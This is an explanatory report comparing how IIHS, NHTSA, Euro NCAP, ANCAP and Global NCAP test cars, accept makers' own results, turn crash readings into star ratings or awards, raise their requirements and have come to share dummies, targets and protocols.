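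Which of a maker's own test results IIHS accepts depends on the maker's record. If IIHS has already rated a car, the maker can submit its own side test and both small overlap tests for the car's successor. For an entirely new model from an established maker, IIHS runs the driver-side small overlap test itself. A maker with no record at IIHS can submit only the passenger-side small overlap test, and only after the car has earned a good rating in IIHS's own driver-side test. Makers can submit automatic braking results only if several of their earlier models did well in such tests.

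IIHS never accepts makers' results for headlights or for the updated moderate overlap test, which has a dummy in the back seat. The passenger-side rule is less reassuring, because the rating depends on whether the maker's film and sensor data are sound. A good result on the driver's side is weak evidence about the passenger side, since some makers have strengthened only the driver's side.

### A check mark on the maker's word

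The American government programme relies on makers most heavily when assessing driver assistance systems. Each year NHTSA asks makers for information about their new cars. If a maker attests that a system passes the agency's test, NHTSA puts a check mark next to that system on its website.

One attestation can produce several marks. A car credited with passing the new automatic braking test also gets the marks for forward collision warning and the two older braking tests. NHTSA lets makers carry attestations over from model year 2026 to 2027 if no hardware or software change affects the system's performance. These rules save work, but a mistaken attestation could give a car four marks for two model years.

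NHTSA does test some of these systems, but in its 2024 notice on pedestrian protection it says only that it selects "a certain number" each year. Under the new rules, a car that fails even one run doesn't qualify for the mark, though it remains legal to sell.

NHTSA has its own evidence that makers' assurances can be wrong. In its lane-keeping test, the car drifts towards the left lane line in some runs and the right in others. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, suggested that if NHTSA wanted to test only one side, makers could attest that their systems worked equally well on both. NHTSA refused because it had seen cars pass on one side and fail on the other, and pass with one kind of lane marking and fail with another. It concluded that "only the Agency's own tests will ensure consistency of results for consumers". This conclusion is hard to reconcile with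 awarding the whole check mark on an attestation. The cases do differ a little, since a maker that attests to a pass should have run the full test, whereas an attestation of symmetry would have replaced half of it.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation favours more self-reporting, arguing in *Reestablishing US Safety Leadership Through a Modernized NCAP* that it would increase the number of vehicles rated each year. It probably would, but more of the ratings would then rest on tests that only the carmaker had run.

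### How NHTSA checks pedestrian results

For pedestrian protection, NHTSA asks for numbers as well as a statement that the car passes. The tests represent a six-year-old child and an average-sized man struck from the side at 25 mph. The maker submits a head injury value, HIC-15, for every point on a grid across the front of the car, which may have 200 points, plus readings for the upper and lower leg. The maker can use computer simulations if it has validated them with physical tests. The head counts for 18 points and the upper and lower leg for nine each, and a car needs 21.6 of the 36 points, or 60%, to pass.

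When NHTSA checks a car, it runs the leg tests itself and replaces the maker's leg scores with its own. For the head, it tests only ten points on the grid. Each gets between zero and one point, in steps of a quarter, and the agency uses the total to correct the maker's predictions:

correction factor = score in NHTSA's ten tests ÷ score the maker predicted for those ten points

In NHTSA's worked example, the maker predicted 5.25 for the ten points and the tests gave 4.5, so the factor is 0.857. This factor reduces the maker's prediction for the part of the grid that needs testing from 63 points to 54. Another 18 points that score automatically because of their position bring the total to 72 out of 136. Scaled to 18, the head score is 9.53, where the maker's figures would have given 10.72. With 4.15 for the upper leg and 8.77 for the lower leg, the car gets 22.45 and still passes. If three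 more of the ten points had each scored a quarter of a point less, the factor would have been 0.714 and the car would have failed with 21.26.

The method makes it risky for a maker to exaggerate, because errors at ten points lower the score for the whole grid. NHTSA allows some leeway by letting a point keep full marks with a test result of up to 722 if the maker predicted a HIC below 650, the level that earns full marks.

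NHTSA took this correction from Euro NCAP, but Euro NCAP runs its own impact tests on the cars whose head results makers predict. NHTSA checks only some cars, which it selects from those it has already approved as passing. Its chance of finding a car that shouldn't have passed depends on how many it checks. Suppose 102 models have passed and five of them shouldn't have. If NHTSA tested ten at random, it would have a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five, and if it tested 30, the chance would be 83%.

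### The cars that nobody submits

NHTSA published its first pedestrian results on 18 September 2026. According to *Pedestrian Safety Test Results for 2027 Vehicle Models*, 102 models from 10 makers met the criteria. A yellow box on each car's page shows whether the car passed, failed, has a rating pending or was not submitted. The announcement gives no totals for the last three groups, so readers can't tell from the 102 passes what share of new cars protect pedestrians well.

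Even the pass rate among submitted cars could mislead. Suppose 60 of 100 models would pass, and makers submit 50 of those 60 but only five of the other 40. Then 50 of the 55 submitted cars pass, or 91%, although only 60% of all the models would. Checking the submitted results more carefully wouldn't remove this bias, because it would exist even if every result were accurate.

The "not submitted" label helps a little. A sceptical buyer might suspect the worst of a car without a result, since a maker with a good one would want to publish it. But there can be innocent reasons for not submitting. Before NHTSA postponed the programme by a year, the Alliance had argued that testing was expensive and that makers would hesitate to do it early if a change in the procedures might force them to start again. NHTSA accepted this as a valid concern. A buyer in the first year can't tell a maker that was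 waiting from one that had tested its car and didn't like the result. NHTSA could find out by buying and testing some popular models that makers hadn't submitted, much as it already does for its crash ratings.

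## Turning results into a rating and raising the pass mark

A laboratory collects dozens of sensor readings, braking runs and inspection notes for each car, but most buyers want a single rating. Even when the results are complete and honest, the programme has to decide how far a good result in one test can make up for a bad one in another. It also has to decide when to raise its requirements, because makers improve their cars until nearly all of them earn the top grade.

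Euro NCAP limits a car's star rating based on its weakest area. NHTSA averages injury risks, and IIHS gives its awards only to cars that meet every requirement.

### How the weakest stage limits Euro NCAP's stars

Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides the assessment into four stages worth 100 points each.

| Stage | Where the points come from |
|---|---|
| Safe Driving | Seat belt and occupant monitoring 30, driver monitoring and controls 30, speed, cruise and steering assistance 40 |
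| Crash Avoidance | Frontal collisions 60, lane departure 20, low-speed collisions 20 |
| Crash Protection | Frontal impact 40, side impact 35, rear impact 5, pedestrians and cyclists 20 |
| Post-Crash Safety | Information for rescuers 40, getting people out 35, emergency calls and braking after the first impact 25 |

A car needs 80 points in every stage for five stars, 70 for four, 60 for three, 50 for two and 40 for one. Euro NCAP calls this the "worst score principle". A car with 95 points in three stages and 62 in the fourth gets three stars.

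Euro NCAP gives the stages different weights (50% for Crash Protection, 20% each for Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance, and 10% for Post-Crash Safety), but it uses them only to pick the best cars in each class at the end of the year. A low score reduces the star rating equally in any stage, which can lead to odd results. Rescue sheets, which give emergency crews information about the car, are worth 35 points in Post-Crash Safety, so a car without them could score at most 65 there and earn at most three stars. A car that scored nothing in the side crash against a pole would lose only 10 points. This imbalance probably matters little in practice, since a maker can supply a rescue sheet cheaply.

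Extra rules, called backstops, deal with serious failures that would otherwise lose a car few points. If any part of a dummy's body is rated red, the worst colour on Euro NCAP's scale, the car can't get more than four stars. This limit would normally apply to a car that failed the pole test. A car must also earn at least 10 of the 20 points for how well its front protects the pedestrians and cyclists it hits. Otherwise it gets none of the 20 points for avoiding frontal collisions with them, so good brakes can't fully make up for a dangerous front.

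Another backstop applies to systems that steer and control the car's speed together while the driver supervises. If a car offers such a system, even as an option, and the system doesn't do enough to keep the driver engaged, the car loses all 30 points for driver engagement and can score at most 70 in Safe Driving. Euro NCAP can also withhold a star rating if its test drivers find a car's false alarms or steering interventions unacceptable on the road. That decision would rest on judgement as well as measurement, so Euro NCAP reserves it for extraordinary cases and would talk to the maker first.

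Near any threshold, a small difference in score can change a car's rating, and Euro NCAP rounds stage scores down, so 79.879 counts as 79. In 2026 it introduced a compensation rule to make the rating more stable, adding that technology in neighbouring stages sometimes addresses the same crashes. A car can use up to five surplus points from one of the first three stages to fill a gap in a neighbouring stage. Points from Crash Avoidance can go to Safe Driving, Crash Protection or both, but points can't move between Safe Driving and Crash Protection. The cut-off is still sharp. For a car with five points to spare in a neighbouring stage, the five-star limit falls from 80 to 75, but the same car with 74 would still lose the fifth star.

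### The BMW and the ZEEKR under the full thresholds

Euro NCAP is phasing in the thresholds for Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance to give carmakers time to adapt. The table compares the five-star requirements with the scores of the first two cars rated under the new system. Euro NCAP had tested both cars' speed-limit displays on the road.

| | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Crash Protection | Post-Crash Safety |
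|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for five stars in 2026 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Needed in 2027 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Needed from 2028 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| BMW iX3 | 73 | 83 | 86 | 95 |
| ZEEKR 7GT | 79 | 89 | 93 | 95 |

Both cars earned five stars in 2026, and the same scores would be enough in 2027. Once every threshold reaches 80, the BMW would be seven points short in Safe Driving. Transferring its three spare points from Crash Avoidance would raise its Safe Driving score to 76, so it would get four stars. Even the maximum transfer of five points would leave that score at 78. The ZEEKR would be one point short in Safe Driving but have nine points to spare in Crash Avoidance, so it could transfer one and keep five stars.

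This calculation assumes the tests stay the same. It is also hypothetical, because Euro NCAP has already rated both cars under the 2026 thresholds.

Euro NCAP reported that the BMW's driver monitoring was less sensitive to brief distraction, and that the car can't detect a badly positioned front passenger or a wrongly worn seat belt. The BMW would drop to four stars because of its cabin monitoring, even though it got full marks in every side crash test. With Euro NCAP's weights, the BMW averages 83.7 and the ZEEKR 89.6, so both would get five stars from a programme that required only an average of 80.

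The ZEEKR did poorly on general controls because drivers have to use a touchscreen for many functions. The new assessment's treatment of physical buttons has attracted a lot of attention, but general controls are worth only five points out of 100, so a car can do badly on them and still get five stars.

A car that only just earned five stars in 2026, with scores of 60, 70, 80 and 80, would get three under the full thresholds. A new three-star car in 2028 could therefore be as good as a two-year-old car with five stars. Euro NCAP publishes the four scores along with the stars, so a careful buyer can spot this, at least until the tests themselves change.

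### How NHTSA turns dummy readings into stars

The American stars come from estimates of how likely people are to be injured. NHTSA set out the current method in NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008). It converts each dummy reading into a probability, using curves that researchers fitted to experiments such as crash tests with human cadavers. The curve for the head uses the head injury criterion, HIC:

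P(head) = Φ((ln HIC − 7.452) ÷ 0.740)

ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. A steady deceleration of 60 g for 15 milliseconds gives a HIC of 418, which corresponds to a 2.8% risk of a serious head injury. At 80 g for the same time, the HIC is 859 and the risk is 17%, so roughly doubling the HIC here multiplies the estimated risk by about six.

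NHTSA then combines the risks for the head, neck, chest and thigh:

P(joint) = 1 − (1 − P(head)) × (1 − P(neck)) × (1 − P(chest)) × (1 − P(thigh))

Each bracketed term is the chance that one body region escapes injury. Multiplying them gives the chance that all four escape, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one is injured. The neck criterion, Nij, combines the force along the neck with the load that bends it. Suppose the driver's dummy records the following readings.

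| Reading | Estimated risk of injury |
|---|---|
| HIC of 418 | 2.8% |
| Nij of 0.3 | 6.7% |
| Chest compression of 25 mm | 2.6% |
| Thigh force of 3 kilonewtons | 1.4% |
| All four combined | 12.9% |

NHTSA divides the combined risk by a baseline of 15%, which was roughly the average risk for the driver in its frontal tests of 2008 cars. The resulting relative risk, in this case 0.86, determines the number of stars. Rollover has different limits for each star rating because it starts from the risk of the car rolling over in a single-vehicle crash.

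| Stars | Relative risk: front, side and overall | Corresponding risk of injury | Risk of rollover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Below 0.67 | Below 10% | Below 10% |
| 4 | 0.67 to below 1.00 | 10% to below 15% | 10% to below 20% |
| 3 | 1.00 to below 1.33 | 15% to below 20% | 20% to below 30% |
| 2 | 1.33 to below 2.67 | 20% to below 40% | 30% to below 40% |
| 1 | 2.67 or more | 40% or more | 40% or more |

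The driver in the example gets four stars. A car that met the legal limits in a frontal crash with 20% to spare would get one star, because NHTSA calculated that its injury risk would be 52.1%, about three and a half times the baseline.

Under this method, several small risks can add up to a mediocre rating. For example, a 4% risk for each of four body regions gives a combined risk of 15.1%, which earns three stars. General Motors proposed a simpler score, a weighted sum of the readings themselves. Ford objected that injury risk usually doesn't rise in proportion to a reading, as the HIC figures above show, and NHTSA agreed.

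The percentages are less exact than they look. NHTSA treats injuries to different body regions as independent, but a frail person is more likely to suffer several at once, so the formula probably overstates the chance of at least one injury. The neck curve also gives a risk of nearly 4% even when Nij is zero. Neither problem matters much for comparing cars, since both affect every car and the baseline.

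The age of the driver matters more. NHTSA's chest formula uses an age of 35, roughly the average for American drivers. If the driver in the example is 65, the same chest compression carries a risk of 13% instead of 2.6%. The combined risk rises to 22.5%, and the rating drops from four stars to two.

### How an average can hide a weak result

To get an overall rating, NHTSA takes a weighted average of the relative risks:

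overall relative risk = 5/12 × front + 4/12 × side + 3/12 × rollover

The weights reflect how many injuries to belted people each type of crash causes. Suppose a car has relative risks of 1.05 in the frontal test, 0.40 in the side tests and 0.60 in rollover. Its overall figure is 0.72, so it gets four stars, even though it gets only three for frontal crashes. A rule like Euro NCAP's would limit it to three overall. Several organisations, including IIHS, warned NHTSA that an overall rating could hide poor results in this way, and the agency agreed to keep publishing the separate ratings as well.

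General Motors wanted NHTSA to weight each seat's score by how often people sit there. NHTSA weighted the seats equally instead, because carmakers would otherwise have had little reason to put advanced safety systems in the back. The frontal score is the average of the driver's and front passenger's scores, and the side score is the average of the scores for the driver and the passenger behind.

Within the driver's side score, however, NHTSA followed the crash statistics, giving the crash with a moving barrier a weight of 80% and the crash into a pole 20%. After averaging, the pole test makes up one thirtieth of the overall rating. In tests of six cars, the driver's average injury risk in the pole test was 64%, more than four times the baseline. A risk that high adds only 0.14 to the overall relative risk, so a car could do very badly in the pole test and still get four or five stars overall.

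Buyers also can't use the overall stars to compare cars of very different weights, because the overall rating includes a frontal test against a fixed wall, which represents a crash with a vehicle of the same weight. They can compare the side and rollover ratings across weight classes.

### The list of requirements for an IIHS award

IIHS doesn't calculate an overall score. It grades each test and gives an award to any car with the right set of grades. IIHS (2026) lists the criteria for this year's awards:

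| Test | Top Safety Pick | Top Safety Pick+ |
|---|---|---|
| Small overlap frontal crash | Good | Good |
| Moderate overlap frontal crash, with a dummy in the back | Good | Good |
| Side crash | Good | Good |
| Headlights on every version | Acceptable or good | Acceptable or good |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians, as standard | Acceptable or good | Good |
| Automatic braking for other vehicles, as standard | Not required | Acceptable or good |

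One inadequate grade disqualifies a car from an award, however well it does elsewhere. The list of winners omits both cars that missed by a single grade and cars that failed everything, so buyers have to look up individual grades to tell them apart.

By 24 March 2026, 63 vehicles had qualified, 45 for Top Safety Pick+ and 18 for Top Safety Pick. More than two thirds had earned the higher award, which suggests that cars good enough for the basic one can usually meet the extra braking requirements too. Many of the vehicles that missed out did not protect back-seat passengers well enough. No minivan won an award, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, called it disappointing that family vehicles still fell short in this area.

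Some cars have improved quickly. The Nissan Murano and the Subaru Ascent both lacked a good grade for the back seat after IIHS revised its measurements in 2024, but both won the higher award in 2026. A few cars qualify only if they were built after a certain date, such as September 2025 for the Kia Sorento, so buyers need to check the build date as well as the model name.

More than a dozen of the cars with the higher award had starting prices below $30,000, and the cheapest, the Kia K4, started at $22,290. SUVs of various sizes received 47 of the 63 awards.

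### How often the requirements rise

IIHS tightened its award criteria in steps. In 2022, it added a dummy in the back seat to one of its crash tests. By 2025, a car needed a good grade in that test for the higher award but only an acceptable one for the basic award. In 2026, it needs a good grade for both.

The braking test with other vehicles followed a similar path. An earlier version, which IIHS dropped in 2022, used fairly low speeds and only a passenger car as the target. The new one runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. IIHS introduced it in 2025 without requiring it for an award. More than 70% of the 85 models tested that year earned an acceptable or good grade, which IIHS then required for the higher award in 2026. Introducing the test before requiring it gave makers warning and showed IIHS that many cars could already meet the requirement.

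Despite the stricter rules, the number of winners rose to 63, from 48 at the same point in 2025. One likely reason is that cars improved. IIHS may also have tested more cars by that date, and it doesn't report what share of the tested models won.

Euro NCAP revises its tests on its longer, three-year timetable. Euro NCAP (2025) called the 2026 revision the largest since it introduced the overall star rating in 2009. If the next revision comes on schedule in 2029, the full thresholds will apply to the 2026 tests for only one year. Makers face easier requirements at first, but they have to keep improving because the next set is almost due by the time the current one reaches full strength.

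NHTSA has moved much more slowly. Its 2008 notice planned the new ratings for model year 2010, but they arrived with model year 2011. They were badly needed because 98% of model year 2007 cars had four or five stars for the driver in the frontal test, whereas fewer than 30% of cars would have had them in 1979.

NHTSA set the new baseline so that an average car would fall on the border between three and four stars. In the frontal tests of 2008 cars, the median risk for the driver was 14%, so only somewhat more than half of those cars would have received four or five stars on the new scale. The agency kept the baseline at 15% every year so that buyers could compare cars of different ages, and said it would consult the public before changing the baseline.

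With a fixed baseline, the stars keep their meaning, but more cars reach the top rating as they improve. By late 2024 most vehicles were getting five stars again, according to Transport Topics' *Four New Technologies Added for 2026 Crash Safety Ratings*. In National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program*, one of the consumer group's directors called the rating "a mere participation trophy". That is unfair to the engineers, since many cars earned five stars by becoming safer in the crashes tested, but a rating most cars share gives buyers little help in choosing between them.

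Euro NCAP, by contrast, keeps its top grade hard to reach, so the meaning of five stars changes every few years. Showing the year prominently beside the stars would reduce this problem, but nothing printed beside NHTSA's stars can distinguish between cars that all have five.

### Why the American update took so long

Between 2011 and 2027, NHTSA made only smaller changes. It added rear visibility systems in 2013, and in 2015 it announced that automatic braking would join the programme for model year 2018. In December 2015, NHTSA (2015) published plans for a much larger upgrade, with new dummies, new injury risk curves and tests for pedestrian protection. It took nearly nine years to reach a final decision on any of the pedestrian tests.

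To speed things up, Congress ordered NHTSA in November 2021 to finish what it had started in 2015, as the agency explains in its 2024 decision on driver assistance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the delay in *Driver Assistance Technologies* (2024). GAO found that NHTSA had missed its own time frames, and recommended that the agency set realistic ones and tell the public about its progress.

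Part of the slowness comes from caution about evidence. In 2008 NHTSA said it would include a driver assistance technology only if it addressed a major crash problem, the agency could estimate its benefits and there was a test for it. It left out lane-keeping systems and automatic braking at the time because it had too little data on their benefits. This caution protects buyers from advice based on guesswork, but it also favours technology that has been on the road for years, even though a rating could do the most good by encouraging makers to adopt something new.

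Late in 2024 NHTSA finally announced the new tests, and the following year it postponed them at the industry's request. NHTSA's notice of postponement lists four complaints from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation:

- NHTSA hadn't published the procedures for its pedestrian protection tests.
- Technical questions about both sets of tests remained open.
- Makers had less than a year to redesign cars, buy equipment, upgrade their test facilities and rearrange their schedules.
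- The new results would only say pass or fail, so buyers couldn't compare cars that passed.

NHTSA accepted that the missing procedures had created uncertainty and that carmakers needed time and money to prepare. It rejected the idea that most cars should be able to pass as soon as a new test begins, because the ratings are meant to go beyond the legal minimum. NHTSA needed time too, because it still had to build two databases for the results and update its website.

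The case for delay was strongest for pedestrian protection, since a maker can't sensibly attest to passing a test that has no published procedure. It was weaker for driver assistance, because NHTSA had published those test protocols in December 2024. Even after the postponement, NHTSA offered the new check marks to any 2026 car whose maker attested that it passed, so the delay mostly kept the older, easier marks available for another year.

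### Pass or fail, or degrees of success

The Alliance's fourth complaint was about more than the timetable. NHTSA's check marks for driver assistance don't affect its star ratings, which depend only on frontal, side and rollover performance.

In 2008, NHTSA considered giving cars letter grades based on three technologies: electronic stability control (which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid), forward collision warning, and lane departure warning. In one version, a car with all three would have earned an A and a car with only one a C. Another version would have given more credit to the technologies that prevented more crashes. The agency estimated that stability control would prevent 59% of crashes in which a car leaves the road, forward collision warning 15% of rear-end crashes, and lane departure warning 6% to 11% of crashes caused by drifting.

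NHTSA tested the ideas on four focus groups of car buyers in the Washington area. The participants overwhelmingly preferred a simple list, and found stars, multiple check marks and letter grades hard to understand even with a key. NHTSA suspected that they liked the list partly because they saw the technologies as "nice to haves" and didn't realise how many deaths the technologies could prevent. If so, their preference is a poor guide to which format would help them most. Four groups from one area are also a small basis for a national programme. NHTSA nevertheless chose a simple display, at first with text labelling each technology as standard or optional.

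By 2025 the industry wanted something more detailed than check marks. The Alliance argued that they don't let buyers distinguish between levels of performance and give manufacturers little reason to make gradual improvements. It also said that NHTSA should have finished its research into what buyers prefer before deciding on the format.

NHTSA agreed that comparative ratings would be useful, but said check marks had worked well so far. The share of vehicles meeting its requirements for forward collision warning rose from about 6% in 2011, when it added the technology, to 92% in 2023. For crash imminent braking, the share rose from under 5% in 2017 to over 80% of 2023 models. NHTSA added that waiting for the research would cause significant further delay.

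Check marks didn't stop good systems from spreading, but these figures don't establish that the marks caused the spread, because IIHS was also testing automatic braking for part of that time. The figures also don't address the Alliance's point about improvement beyond the pass mark. Once a car has its check mark, its maker gains nothing in this programme by making the brakes work at a higher speed.

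The all-or-nothing rule makes the loss of detail worse. A car that touches the target once, at the highest speed, gets the same blank space as a car with no automatic braking at all. A maker that can't meet the standard in every run gets no credit for coming closer, whereas Euro NCAP awards points for partial success.

NHTSA answered that buyers could compare cars by counting their check marks. From model year 2027 there are six for driver assistance: automatic braking, pedestrian braking by day and by night, blind spot warning, blind spot intervention and lane keeping. But counting treats a blind spot warning as equal to automatic braking, and commenters in 2008 had mostly preferred a rating that reflected each technology's benefits to one that simply rose with the number of technologies. NHTSA has the better argument about timing, since a check mark today is more useful than a grade several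 years from now, but the marks leave out too much to serve as a permanent system.

### The roadmap to 2035

Congress requires NHTSA to keep a ten-year roadmap for its ratings and update it at least every four years. The first roadmap covered 2024 to 2033. NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations* listed more advanced dummies, an oblique frontal crash, automatic braking for cyclists and motorcyclists, and a proper rating for crash avoidance.

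In August 2026, less than two years later, the agency proposed to delay much of this. The new roadmap would run from 2026 to 2035, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026). The crash avoidance rating would come a year later than planned. Updated ratings for crash protection, for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and for overall safety would come two years later, along with a new window sticker. The proposal would also drop two old tests and add an updated rating of how easy child seats are to use, due at the end of 2028. Comments closed on 16 October.

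The change to the window sticker has been delayed the longest. A 2015 law required NHTSA to show crash avoidance information on the sticker next to the crash ratings. In March 2026, according to GAO, the Department of Transportation still couldn't give a definite date for completing the rules. Most buyers in a showroom will therefore keep seeing star ratings that most cars share, and will have to visit NHTSA's website for the results that differ between cars.

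Until the crash avoidance rating exists, each new technology will add another check mark. In May 2026 NHTSA proposed a check mark for automatic braking that stops a reversing car from hitting a pedestrian (PolicyRisk, *NHTSA Eyes Pedestrian Braking Scores for New Cars*, 2026). The Alliance asked for more time to respond, and NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period by 30 days.

The gap between the American and European programmes is widest for systems that monitor drivers and help them keep to the speed limit. Euro NCAP already gives up to 25 points for driver monitoring and 20 for speed assistance. Under its proposed roadmap, NHTSA would add speed assistance to its ratings in 2035 and drowsiness monitoring with model year 2036.

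## How separate programmes came to run similar tests

The American government's programme is about ten years behind Euro NCAP on driver monitoring, but its laboratories now test pedestrian protection by launching the same dummy heads at car bonnets, at the same 40 km/h, as European laboratories do. No treaty required this, and although governments negotiate common vehicle regulations through the United Nations, no comparable body sets the tests used for ratings. The tests have become similar through informal harmonization, in which programmes copy one another, draw on the same research, buy the same equipment and sometimes agree to share results.

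### Copying an idea and copying a test

Europe adopted the American programme as its model, according to WardsAuto. It mainly borrowed the idea of crashing new cars harder than the law requires and publishing each model's results, but Euro NCAP chose a different crash test. NHTSA ran the full width of a car into a rigid wall at 35 mph, while Euro NCAP's first frontal test hit only 40% of the car's front.

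ANCAP, the Australasian programme, seems to have copied NHTSA's crash test too. According to *Harmonization of Australian NCAP with EuroNCAP* (2001), it began in 1992 with full-width barrier tests at 56 km/h. That is 35 mph, the same speed as NHTSA's test.

Programmes also borrow small parts of a test, often from the law. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) uses a formula from a UN regulation to help position the seat for the dummy representing a small woman. If the dummy's foot still can't reach the accelerator properly, the laboratory follows the seating procedure in the American frontal crash standard, which uses a support block. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Side Impact Protocol* (2026) takes its rigid pole from another UN regulation. Borrowing saves a programme from having to show that its own procedure is repeatable, and carmakers' laboratories already know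 the legal one.

### The European offset barrier

The 40% overlap test spread because several programmes used the same research. The European Experimental Vehicles Committee (EEVC), a group of government-backed researchers, developed this type of crash test, which uses a honeycomb barrier, for future European law. ANCAP added a similar test soon after 1992, and IIHS began one in 1995. Both were therefore using a European barrier before Europe had its own rating programme.

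Euro NCAP joined them in 1997 and ran the test at 64 km/h, the same speed as IIHS. A carmaker selling in both Europe and the United States could now develop one front structure for both ratings.

Euro NCAP also took its first injury limits from the EEVC. Ellway and colleagues explain that the committee had set these limits for legislation, as a minimum level of protection, so they couldn't be used to identify the best designs. Euro NCAP kept them as the point at which a car scores nothing and added stricter limits for full marks. IIHS set its own boundaries between good and poor. The programmes' crash tests had therefore become much more alike than their methods of judging the results.

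### Shared dummies

Modern dummies are so expensive that no programme would want to develop its own. WardsAuto reported on a demonstration crash of a Zeekr X in which the dummies and car produced 300 channels of data in less than half a second. One of the dummies, a new female model, had a list price of more than €1.3 million.

Side-impact dummies used to differ between regions, so the same car could do well with one dummy and badly with another. Carmakers, governments and laboratories from several regions developed WorldSID as a single replacement. Euro NCAP now puts a WorldSID the size of an average man in its moving-barrier and pole tests. It also uses one to assess far-side protection, where the driver can be thrown towards the middle of the car. The American programme still uses older dummies in its side tests, though NHTSA listed WorldSID as a possible addition in its 2024 roadmap.

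NHTSA led the development of THOR, the newer dummy for frontal crashes, but Euro NCAP used it in ratings first. Just Auto reported that Euro NCAP was introducing THOR along with its moving-barrier test, which arrived in 2020. In NHTSA's 2024 roadmap, THOR was still only a planned update to the agency's own ratings programme.

Even programmes that share a dummy may treat its readings differently. Euro NCAP, for example, takes the worst reading from THOR's four chest sensors and applies its age-based limits. Another programme could use the same dummy and barrier but apply a single limit for all ages, and rank the same cars differently.

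### A foam car that sensors recognise

The soft target in an automatic braking test has to look like a car to both cameras and radar. Just Auto describes one made of foam panels that rides on a low, self-propelled platform. AB Dynamics, which makes the platform, says it is the only one that can reach 130 km/h, a speed carmakers need for Euro NCAP's latest tests.

In its 2024 decision on driver assistance, NHTSA replaced its own target, the Strikable Surrogate Vehicle, with the Global Vehicle Target, a foam car that other programmes already used. A common target matters more in these tests than a common barrier does in a crash test. If two targets reflect radar differently, a car may brake for one and not the other, and it would be hard to tell whether the brakes or the target caused the failure.

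The drawback is that makers have only one target to prepare for. An engineer could tune a system until it recognised the foam car reliably, without making it much better at recognising a dirty van with a ladder on the roof. IIHS's newer braking test reduces this risk a little by adding a motorcycle and a semitrailer.

### How ANCAP joined Euro NCAP

The closest alignment is between ANCAP and Euro NCAP, and it took almost two decades. ANCAP decided in 1999 to harmonize its tests and scoring with Euro NCAP's. It wanted to use European results for cars that were essentially the same in Australia, so it could run fewer tests and spend less.

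Euro NCAP and ANCAP signed a memorandum of understanding, and their technical staff kept in close contact. Euro NCAP audited ANCAP's results. The hardest part may have been comparing the European and Australian specifications of each model. ANCAP had to do this very carefully, because a European rating would mislead Australian buyers if the importer had left out an airbag.

ANCAP says it used both its own and Euro NCAP's rating data from 2015 to 2017, and that the two programmes adopted common protocols and policies in 2018. That April, an experienced Euro NCAP inspector spent a week at crash laboratories in Sydney and Melbourne (ANCAP, 2018). Such visits are useful because staff at two laboratories can read the same protocol and still disagree about, for example, whether a dummy's head struck something hard.

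ANCAP has avoided a lot of testing by using Euro NCAP's results. Of the 27 ratings it had published in 2023 by late November, 25 came from Euro NCAP's tests, according to CarAdvice's *ANCAP crash-testing body turns 30, renews ties with its European counterpart*. ANCAP does its own testing for cars that aren't sold in Europe. The two bodies renewed their agreement in November 2023 to work together more closely (Euro NCAP, 2023).

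ANCAP now also helps to write the protocols. Its chief executive, Carla Hoorweg, said that ANCAP's research on how drivers use assistance systems had gone into the shared criteria for 2026 (Smy, *2026 ANCAP safety protocols are here*). Some local differences remain. ANCAP checks speed-limit recognition against Australian and New Zealand signs, and crash-tests cars with the child seats that families there use. It also wants to encourage automatic emergency calls, which European law has required since 2018 but Australian and New Zealand law does not require.

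Adopting Euro NCAP's approach in full worked for ANCAP partly because ANCAP had little to lose. Australia imports its cars, many of them models that Euro NCAP tests anyway, and a small programme gains far more from a large partner's results than the partner gains in return. The United States would save less by doing the same, because its market is much larger and includes many models not sold in Europe.

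### New programmes that start from Europe's tests

Global NCAP has spread European methods further by supporting programmes in Latin America and Southeast Asia and by testing cars itself where no programme existed. Its tests of the Datsun Go and Maruti Suzuki Swift, published in November 2014, used a 64 km/h offset crash, as Euro NCAP did at the time. ANCAP (2014) reported that all seven Indian models tested by then had received zero stars for adult protection. Global NCAP announced these results at an event in Delhi for India's programme, Bharat NCAP, which didn't start rating cars until 2023.

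A new programme that borrows a protocol gets a method already tried elsewhere, and if a carmaker calls the test unfair, the programme can point to its use in Europe. But it usually starts with an old version. Global NCAP's *AOP protocol 2025* (2025) says it is based on Euro NCAP's protocol for adult occupants. Adult occupant protection was one of four areas in the rating scheme that Euro NCAP introduced in 2009 and replaced in January 2026.

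An older test can be the right choice for a market with weaker cars. The Datsun's body collapsed so badly that the testers thought fitting an airbag would have been pointless. Buyers would have learned nothing more about the Datsun from a more demanding test, and such a test might not have distinguished it from the Swift, which Global NCAP thought an airbag would improve.

### What American law asks for

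American law encourages harmonization but doesn't require it. Under section 24213(c) of the 2021 infrastructure act, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, NHTSA's ten-year roadmap must consider the benefits of consistency with other American and foreign rating systems. The agency must also consult outside experts and interested groups at least once a year on topics including "opportunities to benefit from collaboration or harmonization with third-party safety rating programs".

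NHTSA could consider the benefits of consistency, decide against it, and still meet both duties. In its 2024 decision on driver assistance, the agency said it was harmonizing with other programmes where possible and appropriate.

The pedestrian tests are the best evidence that NHTSA meant this. It took most of the method from Euro NCAP, including the dummy heads and legs, the injury limits and the scoring of each point on the car. It also raised the head's share of the 36 points from 13.5 in its 2023 proposal to 18 in its final decision, the same as Euro NCAP. The main reason was that head injuries are more likely to kill.

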